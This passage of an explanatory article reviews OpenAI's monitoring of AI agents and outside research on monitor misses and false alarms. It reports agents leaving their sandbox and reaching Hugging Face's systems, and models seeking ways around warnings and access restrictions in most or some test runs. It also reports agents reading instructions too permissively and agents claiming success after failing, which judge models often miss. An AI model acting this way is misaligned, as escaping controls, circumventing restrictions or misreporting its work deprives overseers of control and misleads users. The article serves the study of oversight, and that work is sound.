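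OpenAI tested this system on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In a real case in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. These times are encouraging, but two cases don't show how many others the system misses. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed an earlier version of the system over the summer and found several flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed, though the reviewers have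 not verified the fixes.

OpenAI tested how its models respond when they encounter a warning or an access restriction during office work. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra's lower rate can't come from practice on the same tasks. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

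In another set of workplace tests, OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask for approval. Unintended outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. The policy seems to have helped Astra less because it had already learned most of the same caution in training.

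OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. The remaining problems mostly came from eagerness to finish and from reading instructions too permissively. But the flags cover only misbehavior that the judging model detected from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

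The commentator thezvi credits OpenAI for taking a useful model out of service but objects to its general approach. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi writes that a developer who keeps patching the latest issue is "sitting on a time bomb." The objection applies most directly to evaluations made from past incidents. A monitor can in principle recognize a new kind of failure, but OpenAI's published results can't show how often this happens, because they come from incidents the company already knew about or had detected.

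### Missed cases and false alarms

Outside studies suggest that reading more of a run doesn't necessarily improve judgment. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge each step of an agent's work. The models were noticeably worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of the runs, although a Gemini model that reasoned before answering held up fairly well. The models missed small policy violations in long texts and marked correct steps as wrong for breaking constraints that nobody had set. A clear list of the user's constraints might reduce both kinds of error, but the study did not test this.

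Language models can also rely too heavily on an agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success although they had failed. In simulated customer service, this happened in 3 to 48 percent of failed runs, depending on the type of task. Model judges often missed these false reports because they relied on signs such as a confident closing message. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false reports as the best judge. Because such classifiers need earlier examples to learn from, they suit failures that recur in similar tasks but would be much less help with one office manager's request for anonymity.

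False alarms accumulate over a long run just as lapses do. Suppose a monitor checks an agent every 30 minutes for 20 hours, and each check has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm. After 40 checks, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. Reporting only the 1 percent would make the monitor look far less disruptive than it is. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring violations both per step and per run, and it would make sense to measure false alarms the same way.

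Because serious breaches are rare, most alerts can be false even when a monitor catches nearly every breach. If 10 runs in 1,000 contain a breach, and a monitor catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, users receive about 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) cites evidence that repeated false warnings make people trust a monitor less and respond less readily to the next one. OpenAI made its first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. It says this did not weaken the safeguards, but to check that, an outsider would need the rates of missed breaches and false alarms from before and after the tuning.

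*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* proposes sorting the alerts with a second program. The program learns from runs that the monitor confidently classified as safe, then looks for similar runs among the alerts. This could spare users many needless interruptions, but the runs that trigger false alarms may not resemble those the program learned from. For example, a coding session full of security terms can be harmless and still look nothing like an ordinary safe run.
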